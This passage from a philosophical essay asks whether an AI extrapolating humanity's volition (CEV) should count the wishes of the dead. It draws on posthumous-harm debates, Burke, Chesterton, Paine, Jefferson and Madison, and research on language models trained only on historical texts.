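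Ordinary judgements don't clearly favour either side. In Scarre's version of the legend, King Priam of Troy dies content while the Greek fleet that will destroy his city and his family is still at sea. It seems wrong to say that all was well with him. Scarre also invents a painter, Vin Gough, who longs for critical praise, never gets it, and dies in poverty believing he has failed. Critics later call him a genius, yet this hardly seems to improve his miserable life. Scarre thinks these judgements differ because we judge Priam by whether what he built lasted and Vin Gough by how his life felt to him. A painter who had cared only about how posterity judged him would have gained from the later praise.

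Kultgen (2022) argues in *Posthumous Repugnancy* that if small harms can go on accumulating after death, they could eventually turn a wonderful life into one that wasn't worth living. If a life was worth 100 units and later insults reduced its value by 0.01 units a year, its value would fall to zero after 10,000 years. Kultgen concludes that there is no posthumous harm. But if a dead woman's only relevant wish was that nobody should ever insult her, the first insult would frustrate it completely and later ones would add no harm. The harm would accumulate only if each insult frustrated a separate wish, or was bad for her whatever she wanted.

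Heathwood ends his survey without deciding whether posthumous harm is real, and finds this unsettling because so much depends on the answer. A designer who left out the dead on the grounds that nothing can affect them would rely on a claim many philosophers reject.

### Wishes that people outgrow

Even if burying Zed frustrates his desire, nobody has that desire any more, and we often ignore desires like that. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when the boy turned fifty. Brandt saw little reason to consider this desire when planning for his son's lifetime well-being.

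Part of the explanation is that people want many things only if they still want them when the time comes. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises. Someone may want this only if she still feels like swimming then, so if she no longer does, she loses nothing by staying on the beach. The boy's wish was probably conditional in this way, but Zed's can't have been, because he didn't expect to want anything after he died.

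People also want many things only while they are alive to benefit. A farmer who died in 1800 might have wanted a lower salt tax so that he could afford to preserve his pork, and also wanted his descendants to remain Catholic. His wish about salt lapsed when he died, but his wish about his descendants may not have. Scarre describes another Priam, who cares about Troy only because it keeps him in luxury and who is not harmed when the city falls after his death.

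Much of what living people want from a government, such as cheaper salt, matters to them only while they are alive to benefit from it. So an AI that took the dead seriously would find that many of them had no remaining stake in most subjects. Those who died as babies would have no stake in any subject, at least if posthumous interests depend on desires, because they never formed a wish about a world without them.

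Some unconditional wishes also seem to stop giving people strong reasons to act. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to become one even if he later lost the desire. When he was older, he no longer wanted to write poems, though he still thought poetry was just as worthwhile. Most people would find it hard to believe that his old wish gave him a strong reason to write them anyway. If he could ignore what he had wanted for 17 years, it is unclear why strangers should act on what a dead person wanted.

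One reply is that Parfit lost interest in being a poet, whereas Zed never lost interest in cremation. Asker (2024) develops this idea in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, arguing that frustrating a desire can harm someone who never abandoned it, and that losing a desire through death or a stroke doesn't count as abandoning it. In one of her cases, Alex wants his family to read Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his funeral, but after careful thought he decides he would prefer her "On Aging". Once he dies, both wishes are in the past, but his family plainly has more reason to read "On Aging".

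Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that Parfit can dismiss desires we no longer care about without concluding that nothing that happens after our deaths matters.

Heathwood isn't fully satisfied by the distinction between changing one's mind and losing a desire in some other way. If Brandt's son forgot about the roller coaster because he hit his head, we could still ignore the wish on his fiftieth birthday. But by then he would have other wishes about how to spend the day, and following the old one might spoil it. Zed has no new wishes that could conflict with the old one.

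Douglas Portmore objects that a person's final wish can be arbitrary. If Alex changed his mind every week, the poem that counted would depend on the day he died. Asker replies that one can limit the principle to stable, long-standing desires. CEV would treat Alex in much the same way, since his frequent changes of mind would give his volition a lot of spread.

Krister Bykvist argues that preference-based theories can deal with outgrown wishes without excluding every past preference just because it is past. Asker also cites him for the claim that desires expressing ideals, such as a desire to stay true to one's religion, are often unconditional. Dead people's wishes for comfort and convenience have mostly lapsed, so their remaining wishes would be disproportionately about religion, family, honour and country. An AI that combined these with the wishes of the living would add a great deal of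 weight to wishes on the subjects where people disagree most bitterly.

### How much could the past outweigh the present?

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks what preference utilitarianism implies if past preferences count as much as present ones. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. He imagines that Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling but now mildly favours it. If her old preference had a strength of 10 and her new one has a strength of 6, simply adding up the preferences on each side implies that Tom should keep the house, even though neither of them now wants to keep it.

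His other, more extreme example compares two worlds. In the first, people are alive and enjoying the experiences they want. In the second, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist after their deaths do exist. If the wishes of the dead were strong enough, a preference utilitarian would have to choose the second world.

This problem matters in the actual world because far more people have died than are now alive. If even one in ten of the dead had held an unconditional wish on some subject, those people would outnumber everyone now alive, and numbers carry some weight in CEV.

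One could count past wishes only where they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this as a theory of value, because if satisfying a wish is good in itself, it should be good whether or not somebody else objects. That objection is a problem for preference utilitarians, but it needn't rule out using the idea in a decision procedure. An AI could use the wishes of the dead to choose between options that the living regard as equally good, much as Tom might keep the house for his parents' sake if his sister didn't care either way.

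It is less clear whether the claims of the dead should fade with time. Scarre thinks it would probably have been less bad for Priam if Troy had fallen a hundred years after his death, because he would have cared less about descendants he never knew. But in *Speaking of the Dead* he argues that a person's moral claims don't weaken as the centuries pass, so a lie about Cleopatra wrongs her as much as a lie about Princess Diana wrongs Diana. The two views are compatible if the strength of a claim depends on how much the person cared, not on how long ago they died. In that case, an AI couldn't justify discounting the claims of everyone who died before 1900 by a fixed percentage. A poet who longed for readers in 2,000 years, for example, might have a stronger interest in the distant future than in the decade after her death.

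### From having an interest to having a say

Bengtson thinks it is enough that a decision affects someone's legal position, so his argument doesn't depend entirely on posthumous harm. After Steve Jobs died, the US patent office granted 141 patents in his name. Bengtson says this gave Jobs new legal powers, so on the all-affected principle he would have a claim to take part in decisions about patent law.

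The Jobs example is weaker than Zed's. Companies usually own the patents on their employees' inventions, and only living people at Apple could use or license those patents. A change in patent law might affect Jobs's reputation as an inventor, but that would matter to him only if he had a posthumous interest in his reputation.

If Zed has such interests, the all-affected principle seems to include him. Bengtson describes two ways a democracy could act on this. A person could write in her will how she would vote and which issues she cared about most, and a trustee could cast votes for her after her death. Or a third of a parliament's members could have the right to delay a bill, or to demand a referendum on it, if it seriously conflicted with what dead people had wanted.

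Some voters die before anyone counts their ballots. Horton (2021), in *The Dead Voter Rule*, notes that more than 100 million Americans voted before election day in November 2020. Most states once rejected the ballots of people who died before election day, but the law is now unsettled. Counting such a ballot is a much smaller step than relying on Bengtson's trustee, because the voter chose among the actual candidates a few weeks earlier, while the trustee might have to apply a will from 1990 to an election in 2040.

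A student newspaper article, Obiter Dicta's *The Voting Dead*, considers the objection that nobody can persuade the dead to change their minds. It replies that many stubborn or uninformed living people have the vote, and nobody can persuade them either. But a stubborn man might still learn from the results of a policy he supported, especially if he has to live with them. (Whether an AI could bring the opinions of the dead up to date is a separate matter.)

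Bengtson doesn't want to enfranchise the dead, because he doesn't accept the all-affected principle. He and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examine three reasons to give affected people a say: it lets them protect their interests, it lets them govern themselves, and it produces the best results overall. They argue that none of these explains why a particular affected person must be included. On self-government, for example, Bengtson uses Daniel Viehoff's point that when a group votes on how its members should live, each member gains a tiny share of control over everyone else but loses a large share of control over their own life.

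By Viehoff's reasoning, living voters accept limits on their own lives in return for a small share of control over others. A dead voter would gain the same share but give up nothing, because no law can limit what he does. He could vote to ban work on Sundays, for example, without ever losing a day's pay.

The dead have a better case if the reason for counting people is to protect their interests. A trustee who voted to preserve Venice could protect the interests of a woman who had spent her life trying to save it. But a court can protect the dead without giving them a share in every decision, for example by enforcing their wills or protecting their graves.

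Rejecting the all-affected principle completely would weaken Baum's fairness argument for consulting society, which relies on a version of it. One could instead narrow the principle to people who have to live with the result, which would include infants but exclude the dead. A supporter of Bengtson's argument could call this change arbitrary, because the original principle was about having one's interests affected, not about being alive to live with the result. One reason for the change is Viehoff's point that people who will live under a rule have something of their own to lose if they choose badly.

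### Respect without a vote

Owing someone a duty doesn't usually mean giving them a say in your decisions. The French police have duties to a Japanese tourist in Paris, such as not searching her room without a reason, but she can't vote for the president of France. In the same way, the living could have duties to the dead without the dead having standing in CEV.

Such duties may not depend on posthumous harm. Heathwood notes that burying Zed might break a promise to him or violate his rights, whether or not it makes his life worse. Partridge, who denied that anything can harm the dead, accepted that the living can wrong them. But someone who doubts that Zed can suffer harm when he doesn't exist may also doubt that he can have rights then.

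A more sceptical view is that we have duties concerning the dead only because of the living. *What we owe the past*, a forum post, argues for honouring past people's wishes. One commenter on it thinks societies probably run more smoothly if people can expect others to carry out their wishes after they die, but sees little other reason to honour those wishes. Three cases help to distinguish these views.

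If a man leaves his savings to his niece, following the will protects her and reassures everyone else who plans to leave money to somebody. These reasons concern the living, though many people would add that the savings were his to give. That authority has limits. One woman's will ordered her executor to demolish her house in St Louis, but neighbours objected, and in 1975 a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition. Her claim over her own property had to be weighed against the claims of the people who still lived on the street, and nobody thought it entitled her to a vote on the city's planning rules.

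**A deathbed promise.** A son, alone with his dying mother, promises to scatter her ashes at sea. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it wouldn't upset anyone or make other people trust each other less. Most people would still think it wrong, as *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* observes of deathbed promises in general. This is the best of the three cases for a duty owed to the dead person herself. But the promise binds only the son, who chose to make it. It gives his mother no authority over her neighbours, and wouldn't have if she had lived.

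Suppose a man who died in 1900 wanted nobody ever to work on a Sunday. Nobody had promised him this, and other people's Sundays did not belong to him. Parfit gives a similar example of meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed. It is odd to think that her success years later would be good for him if he never heard about it. Many philosophers therefore think that only desires about a person's own life count towards that person's interests.

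But the line is hard to draw. On one theory Parfit considers, the destruction of Venice after his death would be bad for him if he had worked for fifty years to save it, because his life's work would have been in vain, but not if he had merely wanted the city to survive. If the man who died in 1900 had spent his life campaigning for a day of rest, every shop that opens on a Sunday might be bad for him. This would give campaigners far more posthumous interests than people who held the same beliefs quietly, and many of those interests would concern how other people should live.

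The three cases pose a problem for anyone who wants the dead to have standing in CEV. The dead's strongest claims are over their own property and the promises people made to them, but an AI could respect those without extrapolating anyone's values. A share in the extrapolation would matter most for rules that govern everybody, and the dead's wishes about those rules are mainly wishes about strangers. CEV does count such wishes when living people have them, but a living man who wants to ban work on Sundays would have to obey the ban himself, unlike the man who died in 1900.

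Recognizing duties to the dead without giving them standing also has a weakness, because those duties would be honored only if the extrapolated living still wanted to honor them. In an ordinary country, a court can enforce a will even if most people would like to ignore it, but CEV has no authority above the combined volition of the people it counts. Even people who saw that breaking the promise about the ashes wronged the mother might not care enough to insist on keeping it.

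Bengtson's idea of a right to delay a bill suggests a modest safeguard. Before overriding a will or a promise to someone who has died, the AI could be required to present the dead person's case to the extrapolated living and ask them to decide again.

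## Does tradition amount to a vote for our ancestors?

The dead still influence the living through the laws, religions and customs they left behind. If following a custom counts as letting our ancestors vote, they may already have a say in CEV, because the living people in the extrapolation base grew up with those customs. One could also conclude that the dead have always deserved a vote. People who compare tradition to a vote often cite Edmund Burke and G. K. Chesterton, who meant quite different things.

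### Burke's partnership

In 1789 a minister named Richard Price preached that the English had a right to choose their governors, dismiss them for misconduct and frame a government for themselves. Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, answered in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that the English had always claimed their liberties as "an entailed inheritance". An entail kept an estate in one family by preventing any single heir from selling it.

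In his best-known passage, Burke says a state is more than a business partnership in pepper and coffee, which the partners can dissolve when they like. Its aims take many generations to achieve, so the partnership joins the living to "those who are dead, and those who are to be born".

The dead don't vote in this partnership. Burke calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters", who mustn't wreck a house that others will live in after them. They have to maintain the house, but they don't have to follow the previous tenants' tastes. Burke also allowed improvement, as long as reformers were cautious and didn't begin by pulling everything down.

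Burke rejected headcounts even among the living. To the argument that 24 million French people should prevail over 200,000, he replied that this would be true if a constitution were "a problem of arithmetic". He also denied that anyone had an original right to a share in political power, and thought convention had to settle who got one. Since he believed the living had no natural right to a vote, he was hardly demanding one for the dead.

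### Chesterton's democracy of the dead

The phrase "the democracy of the dead" is Chesterton's, not Burke's. It appears in the fourth chapter of *Orthodoxy* (Chesterton, 1908), published more than a century after Burke died. Chesterton first writes that "Tradition means giving votes to the most obscure of all classes, our ancestors", and then calls it the democracy of the dead. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Tradition Is the Democracy of the Dead* notes that people usually quote the two sentences in reverse.

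Unlike Burke, Chesterton argued as a democrat. He had grown up a Liberal and said he could never understand why anyone thought democracy and tradition were opposed. He was mostly defending popular beliefs and legends against experts. He says most of the people in a village tell the legend, while one man, who is probably mad, writes the history book. He likens the objection that people in the past were ignorant to the complaint that voters in the slums are ignorant, and says both belong at the Carlton Club, a Conservative club in London.

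People who repeat the phrase may be making any of three arguments: that excluding the dead is unfair, that old customs contain useful evidence, or that we owe our ancestors something. Only the first directly supports giving the dead standing in CEV.

### Is death like low birth?

Chesterton argues from fairness that we should object to disqualifying people by "the accident of death", just as democrats object to disqualifying them by "the accident of birth". If he is right, the dead have a claim whether or not they were wise, just as foolish living people do.

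But death is a better reason than low birth for denying someone a vote, because a groom and a duke both have to live under the law, and the dead man who wanted to ban work on Sundays doesn't. Chesterton's comparison would also support giving votes to people who haven't been born yet, since they don't "happen to be walking about" either, but he says nothing about that.

Chesterton's own account of democracy creates another difficulty. He says people should govern themselves even if they do it badly, just as they should write their own love letters and blow their own noses. Our ancestors can't do this, so someone alive would have to decide what they wanted and vote for them. That is more like having a nurse blow your nose, one of the modern ideas Chesterton makes fun of.

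In *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, Lam takes the idea literally. He imagines a country where wills like the ones Bengtson describes would count in every later election, so that dead voters would eventually outnumber living ones. Lam thinks we have overwhelmingly good reasons to reject such a country, but he notes that we are much less certain about money, and let rich people direct their fortunes long after they die.

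### Old customs as evidence

Burke defends inherited habits mainly by arguing that each person's own stock of reason is small. He thinks people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages", because a custom may preserve a lesson even when nobody remembers learning it.

After a tsunami in 1933, the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi put up a stone warning people not to build homes below it. The residents obeyed, and in 2011 a tsunami stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. They had good reason to follow the advice regardless of how many dead people agreed with it, and a living geologist who gave the same warning would have deserved the same attention.

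The strength of this kind of evidence depends on how people came to agree. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right. If they all judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one person judges and the other hundred copy her, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A custom that has lasted for forty generations may therefore have been tested by each of them, or tested only by the first and copied by the rest.

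A defender of custom could reply that really harmful customs die out, because the people who follow them suffer and eventually stop. This is plausible when everybody suffers, as they would if they all built houses below the tsunami line, but much less plausible when a custom harms only people who have no power to change it.

In CEV, the argument from evidence doesn't justify giving the dead standing. Extrapolation should already include whatever the living can learn from old customs. If the AI also gave the dead a share of influence because their customs were wise, it would count the same evidence twice.

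### Paine on governing beyond the grave

Paine's *The Rights of Man* (1791) is one of the most famous replies to Burke. The Parliament that put William and Mary on the throne had promised that the English people would submit to them and their heirs for ever. Burke argued that this promise meant the nation had given up any right to choose its rulers. Paine answered that no generation owns the next, and he mocked "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". He argued that English law didn't even let a father control his son after the age of 21, so a dead Parliament could have no right to control everyone.

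Paine explains that old laws stay in force only because the living could repeal them and haven't, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". On this account, the living decide whether to keep a tradition, and their ancestors only proposed it.

Paine objected to the authority of the dead, and his objection still allows the people of Aneyoshi to learn from the stone. His explanation of consent is weaker, because people often leave an old law in place out of habit or because they have never heard of it. Extrapolation could improve on it by working out which customs people would keep if they understood them.

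Paine's argument also applies to people now alive. If an AI used the values of everyone alive in a given year to fix rules for all later generations, those people would be in the same position as the Parliament Paine attacked.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson had already tried to calculate when the authority of the dead ends. He set out the calculation in September 1789 in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, which starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use someone else's property and keep what it produces, without using up the property itself.

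This is very close to the position of Burke's life-renter, but Burke wanted to stop the present tenants from knocking down the house, while Jefferson wanted to stop earlier tenants from leaving them with debts and rules. Jefferson imagines that two dead kings of France had borrowed so much from lenders in Genoa that the interest equalled the entire income from French land. He says the living French would not have to leave and hand over the country, because their right to the land comes from nature and not from their predecessors.

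He first takes a simple case in which everyone in a generation is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people were born each year and died at those ages. Its population would stay at 617,703.

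| Who counts | Number of people | Half are dead after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 617,703 | 24 years 8 months |
| People over 21 | 348,417 | 18 years 8 months |

Jefferson used the second row and rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead. He concluded that every law and constitution "naturally expires" after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

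In this calculation, Jefferson counts only adults as "the living," which leaves out the 269,286 people under 21, about 44% of the population. A bare majority of the adults would be about 174,000 people, or 28% of everyone alive. Someone who was 20 when the adults passed a law would have had no say in it but could spend 18 years of adult life under it. If Jefferson had counted children, laws could have lasted about six years longer by his figures, because the young have more time left to live.

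The term also depends on how long people live. At a rich country's death rates today, it would be more than 30 years. If an AI ended ageing, half of the adults might never die, and old laws would then last for ever under a rule meant to free people from them.

Jefferson expected the objection that each generation can repeal whatever laws it dislikes. He replied that the people can't easily assemble, their representatives are often corrupt or unfairly chosen, and factions get in the way. A law that expires gives the living more control than one they have to organise to repeal.

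### Madison's replies

Madison admired the idea but doubted that it would work. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), he agreed that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. He argued that "the improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. Some debts also pay for things that later generations need, such as defeating an invader, and might take more than 19 years to repay.

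In this argument from debt, Madison says the living can repay the dead for their improvements only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. Suppose a village drained a marsh a century ago and asked that there always be a public path across it. The farmers who now grow wheat there would owe the dead that path. But Madison adds that the living should never owe more than they received. The farmers' debt concerns only the marsh, so it wouldn't give the people who drained it a say in who may marry or whether humanity should settle other planets.

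He also worried about what would happen as the nineteenth year approached. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they would all be about to lapse at once. Land would lose value, people would have less reason to work, and the shrewdest would profit from the confusion. A constitution that people kept rewriting would lose the respect that comes with age, which Madison thought even the most enlightened nation might need. (On this point he sounds rather like Burke.)

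Madison's deepest objection concerns consent. Jefferson assumed that a majority can bind everyone else, but Madison thought this power came from an agreement to accept majority rule, not from a law of nature. Someone born later never took part in that agreement. Unless we can infer her assent from her silence, everybody would have to approve every law again each time a new person came of age. In Jefferson's imaginary society, 10,675 people turn 21 each year, so this would happen about 29 times a day.

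Tacit assent solves that problem, but it's only convincing when people could have objected. A baby can't object to a constitution, so nobody should take her silence as approval. Madison accepts that relying on tacit assent is dangerous and hopes a well-designed government can limit the danger.

### Do we owe the past a future?

More recent philosophers have developed the argument from debt without relying on property. Janna Thompson, in *Obligations of Justice and the Interests of the Dead*, argues that present citizens shouldn't ignore or discount what past generations wanted for later ones. She rejects three excuses for doing so: that the dead can't experience anything, that we can't easily discover their interests, and that political decisions belong to the living. Paine and Jefferson relied on the third.

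Thompson's book *Intergenerational Justice* bases duties to past people on what she calls lifetime-transcending interests, meaning interests in things beyond one's lifetime. She thinks that if we expect our successors to keep our treaties and look after what we built, we should do the same for our predecessors. This gives most people a reason to take the dead seriously, but it is less clear what it requires of someone who wants nothing from later generations.

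In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that letting humanity die out, even if everyone alive freely agreed to it, would wrong our ancestors, many of whom gave up their comfort or their lives for the sake of people who came later. Some moral theories imply instead that this would be fine, because nobody would be left to complain.

They support this with a story about a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and loses ten years of his own life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift, even though he never promised to stay sober. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond their duty, reasonably expecting it to let others achieve some greater good, those others wrong that person by failing to pursue it.

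In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that it isn't clear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and that wasting a sacrifice doesn't necessarily betray anyone's trust. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will spend it on their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, they haven't betrayed you, because they never agreed to your plan. Nor did we agree to anything with people who died before we were born. She also thinks the argument assumes, without support, that future people benefit from coming into existence.

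In Campbell and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), Kaczmarek and Beard reply that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, so there needn't be a point at which we have realised enough of the benefit. They think the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified, since giving up a kitchen they desperately want could be too much to ask. As for existence, they say we are grateful to the people who prevented a nuclear war, although many of us would never have been born if one had happened.

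Their account of trust matters more for CEV than the dispute about extinction. They write that people who leave unfinished business expect others to respond to moral reasons, "and not to my wishes, dreams, and hopes". A soldier who died fighting for democracy may have a claim on us not to waste his sacrifice. But this gives his opinions about religion or marriage no authority over us, yet CEV would count him by extrapolating those opinions. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a duty to use what he gave us well, not a share for him in the result.

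### Whose customs survived?

All these arguments are about what "our ancestors" wanted or gave, but some ancestors had far more influence than others over the customs that lasted. For centuries, English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and Parliament didn't end most of that control until 1882. Women couldn't vote in parliamentary elections during that time. If we treat the custom as our ancestors' vote, we count millions of wives as supporters of a rule nobody asked them about.

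In an imaginary village of 50 men and 50 women, 40 of the men and five of the women want to keep such a custom. It survives by 40 votes to 10 if only the men vote, but loses by 55 to 45 if everyone does. If all our ancestors had had a vote, they might therefore have abolished some of the traditions that people now defend in the name of a democracy of the dead.

This wouldn't have bothered Burke much, since he thought property should be "out of all proportion, predominant in the representation". It is a bigger problem for Chesterton, who wanted to listen to the obscure. His best reply is that he meant a different kind of tradition. He says he learned his philosophy in the nursery, usually from a nurse, and he trusted "old wives' fables" over the facts of people who saw life from outside. Women and poor people did help to make fairy tales, songs and proverbs, so his idea fits these much better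 than it fits the law of property.

Slavery poses a similar problem for tacit assent. In the census of 1790, the year of Madison's letter, about 39% of the people in Virginia were enslaved. Madison and Jefferson both enslaved people there. Since rebels could expect to be killed, nobody could reasonably take the fact that enslaved people seldom rebelled as assent to Virginia's laws.

Enslaved workers also fit badly into Kaczmarek and Beard's account, which concerns sacrifices that people choose to make. They cleared land and built houses that benefited later generations, but their owners forced them to do it. It would be strange if we owed a debt to someone who volunteered ten years of his life but not to someone who was forced to work for her whole life.

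We can explain what we owe her without calling her labour a gift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* defends duties to past people that rest partly on the rights they had while alive. Stemplowska's *Duties to the Dead* argues that the living can sometimes mitigate an injustice after its victim has died, and that they then sometimes have a duty to do so. One example might be Britain's 1966 pardon of Timothy Evans, whom it had hanged in 1950 for a murder that another man probably committed.

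Duties of this kind are strongest towards the people whom past laws and customs treated worst, and we could hardly fulfil them by preserving those customs.

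## Could the wishes of past generations be known and updated?

If the designers decided to count the dead after all, the AI would need to find out what dead people had valued, and then work out what they would value if they knew what we know now. Both tasks are easier with living people, because the AI can examine their brains and they can object when it misjudges their values. Neither is possible with the dead, apart from a few cryonics patients.

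### What the dead left behind

Wills are unusually direct evidence of what people wanted after their deaths. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a project in which Cummins and Noble used language models to identify religious language in British wills from 1300 to 1850. Cummins and Noble wanted to separate sincere belief from convention, since a man who left his soul to God may have meant it, or the clerk may have put the same phrase in every will. In another project, Ash and Xue classified old proverbs to measure how much people in different regions valued hard work, individualism and innovation.

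These records preserve some people's wishes much better than others'. People with nothing to leave seldom made wills, and before 1882 an English wife usually needed her husband's consent to make one. Letters come from people who could write or could find someone to write for them, and laws mostly show what legislators wanted. Court records include many poor people, but a defendant facing execution for theft had good reasons to hide what he thought.

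Oral tradition can preserve the values of people who never wrote anything, though each teller may change the story. First-hand testimony also depends on who is listening. In the 1930s a US government project collected the memories of more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people. Most of the interviewers were white and many of the interviewees lived under segregation, so the interviewees may have been careful about what they said.

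For most of the dead, even less survives. By one widely used estimate, nearly half of all people who have ever lived were born before AD 1, and almost none of them left any writing.

### Models trained only on old texts

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Ordinary models learn from modern text, so their answers about 1913 inevitably reflect what happened later. Göttlich and colleagues compare this to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. Several teams have therefore trained models only on texts written before a cut-off date. In 2024 Michael Varnum and colleagues suggested using such models to stand in for dead people in surveys, and the Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* proposes simulating whole populations of "virtual ancestors".

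In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, one of the largest of these models. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. To teach it to hold a conversation, they gave it examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. This training left a smaller version writing in listicles. Their filter also missed some later texts, so Talkie can give details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

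Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM on texts from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they limited each example answer to words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the". When tested on more than 2,000 historical events, the model generally assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, as one would expect if the cut-off worked.

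It also answered fewer than 1% of questions about later events correctly. But even the better of its two conversational versions gave the right year and accurate details for only about 6% of the earlier events, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. One of its answers contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to library records that dated some journals by the year the series began.

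Göttlich's team in Zurich has built a similar family of models, Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write like someone from a particular time and place. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India, and the model must answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way before Macaulay got involved, while a colonial government report of 1882 gave Macaulay much of the credit. A model that could produce only a general "voice of the period" would miss this disagreement.

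The best commercial models scored about 72 on tasks that required new writing, where genuine passages average 90. Talkie scored 33, but it did best on a separate test of how much probability each model gave to the genuine answers. The commercial models tended to caricature the past, for instance by making female characters too pious. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) had earlier found that a modern model with extra training on old texts could fool an automated judge, but that human readers could still tell its writing from genuine period prose.

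### Whose views do the models reproduce?

Even a perfect imitation of old prose wouldn't be a survey of what people thought. Books from Harvard's library supply almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text, and London court proceedings supply 0.07%. For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen (2026) asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, job and home. Nearly all answered as men, many of them in London, with jobs such as physician and journalist. When Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860, so the model doesn't reliably represent even one generation.

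In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences on moral subjects. One completion described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" because racial differences were hostile to marital harmony. The researchers warn that such answers extrapolate from what people wrote and preserved, and don't establish what the population believed. Luo and colleagues similarly describe their model as reflecting one possible worldview from 1913, and add that later social values could have leaked into it without their tests detecting them.

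*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) distinguishes claims about texts, the wider discourse they belong to, and populations, and argues that historical language models don't simulate past minds or populations. Extrapolating volitions would require even more than a claim about a population, because CEV starts from individual people.

### People who left no record

A washerwoman who died in Leeds in 1840 might be recorded only in the parish registers, which give the dates of her baptism, marriage and burial and show that she signed the marriage register with a cross. To work out what she valued, the AI would have to rely on what it knew about women like her, and most of that would come from the ministers, employers and novelists who wrote about them.

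The assumptions used to fill gaps in the record can decide the result. Suppose a village had 1,000 people, and 100 of them left letters. Of these writers, 80 wanted to fence off the common land. If the designers assume that the other 900 people felt the same way as the writers, 80% of the village wanted the fences. If they assume that only one in five of the others did, because poor families grazed their animals on the common, the figure is 26%.

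Other evidence, such as petitions or fines for breaking fences, could help choose between these assumptions, and a superintelligent AI might notice traces that historians miss. But if nothing that survives depends on what the washerwoman wanted, no amount of intelligence can recover it. The AI could consider every version of her that fits the registers, but her volition would have so much spread that Yudkowsky's rules would give it very little weight. Choosing the most typical version would reduce the spread, but the AI would have largely invented the person whose wishes it counted.

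Breen suggests using parish registers, court testimony and lists of dead people's possessions to create a thousand plausible French people of the late 18th century, who would debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. This could be useful to historians. But Breen describes the output as structured speculation about possible Frances, and CEV would need to know what the actual French people wanted.

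### Should the past have a veto?

Even with perfect records, the AI would have to update the dead's wishes. A passage in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay shows why. He considers whether someone should look at the future the AI is about to create, perhaps a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject it. He then asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?"

He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that Black people were people, instead of letting the white people in each state vote on it. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

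In this comparison, the Americans of 1800 stand for us. Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would contain things that horrify people alive today, so our horror would be an unreliable reason to reject it. He still treats both checking and not checking that future as serious decisions.

The example also counts against giving the dead a say based on the wishes they held when alive. Yudkowsky wants the AI to listen to warnings from people's wiser future selves, but the Americans of 1800 would be objecting before they had gained any of that wisdom.

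### Raw wishes and updated wishes

If the AI uses the dead's wishes as they were, it will act on beliefs we know to be false, which is like giving Fred box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. But if it updates their wishes completely, the dead may want mostly the same things as we do, so including them may add very little.

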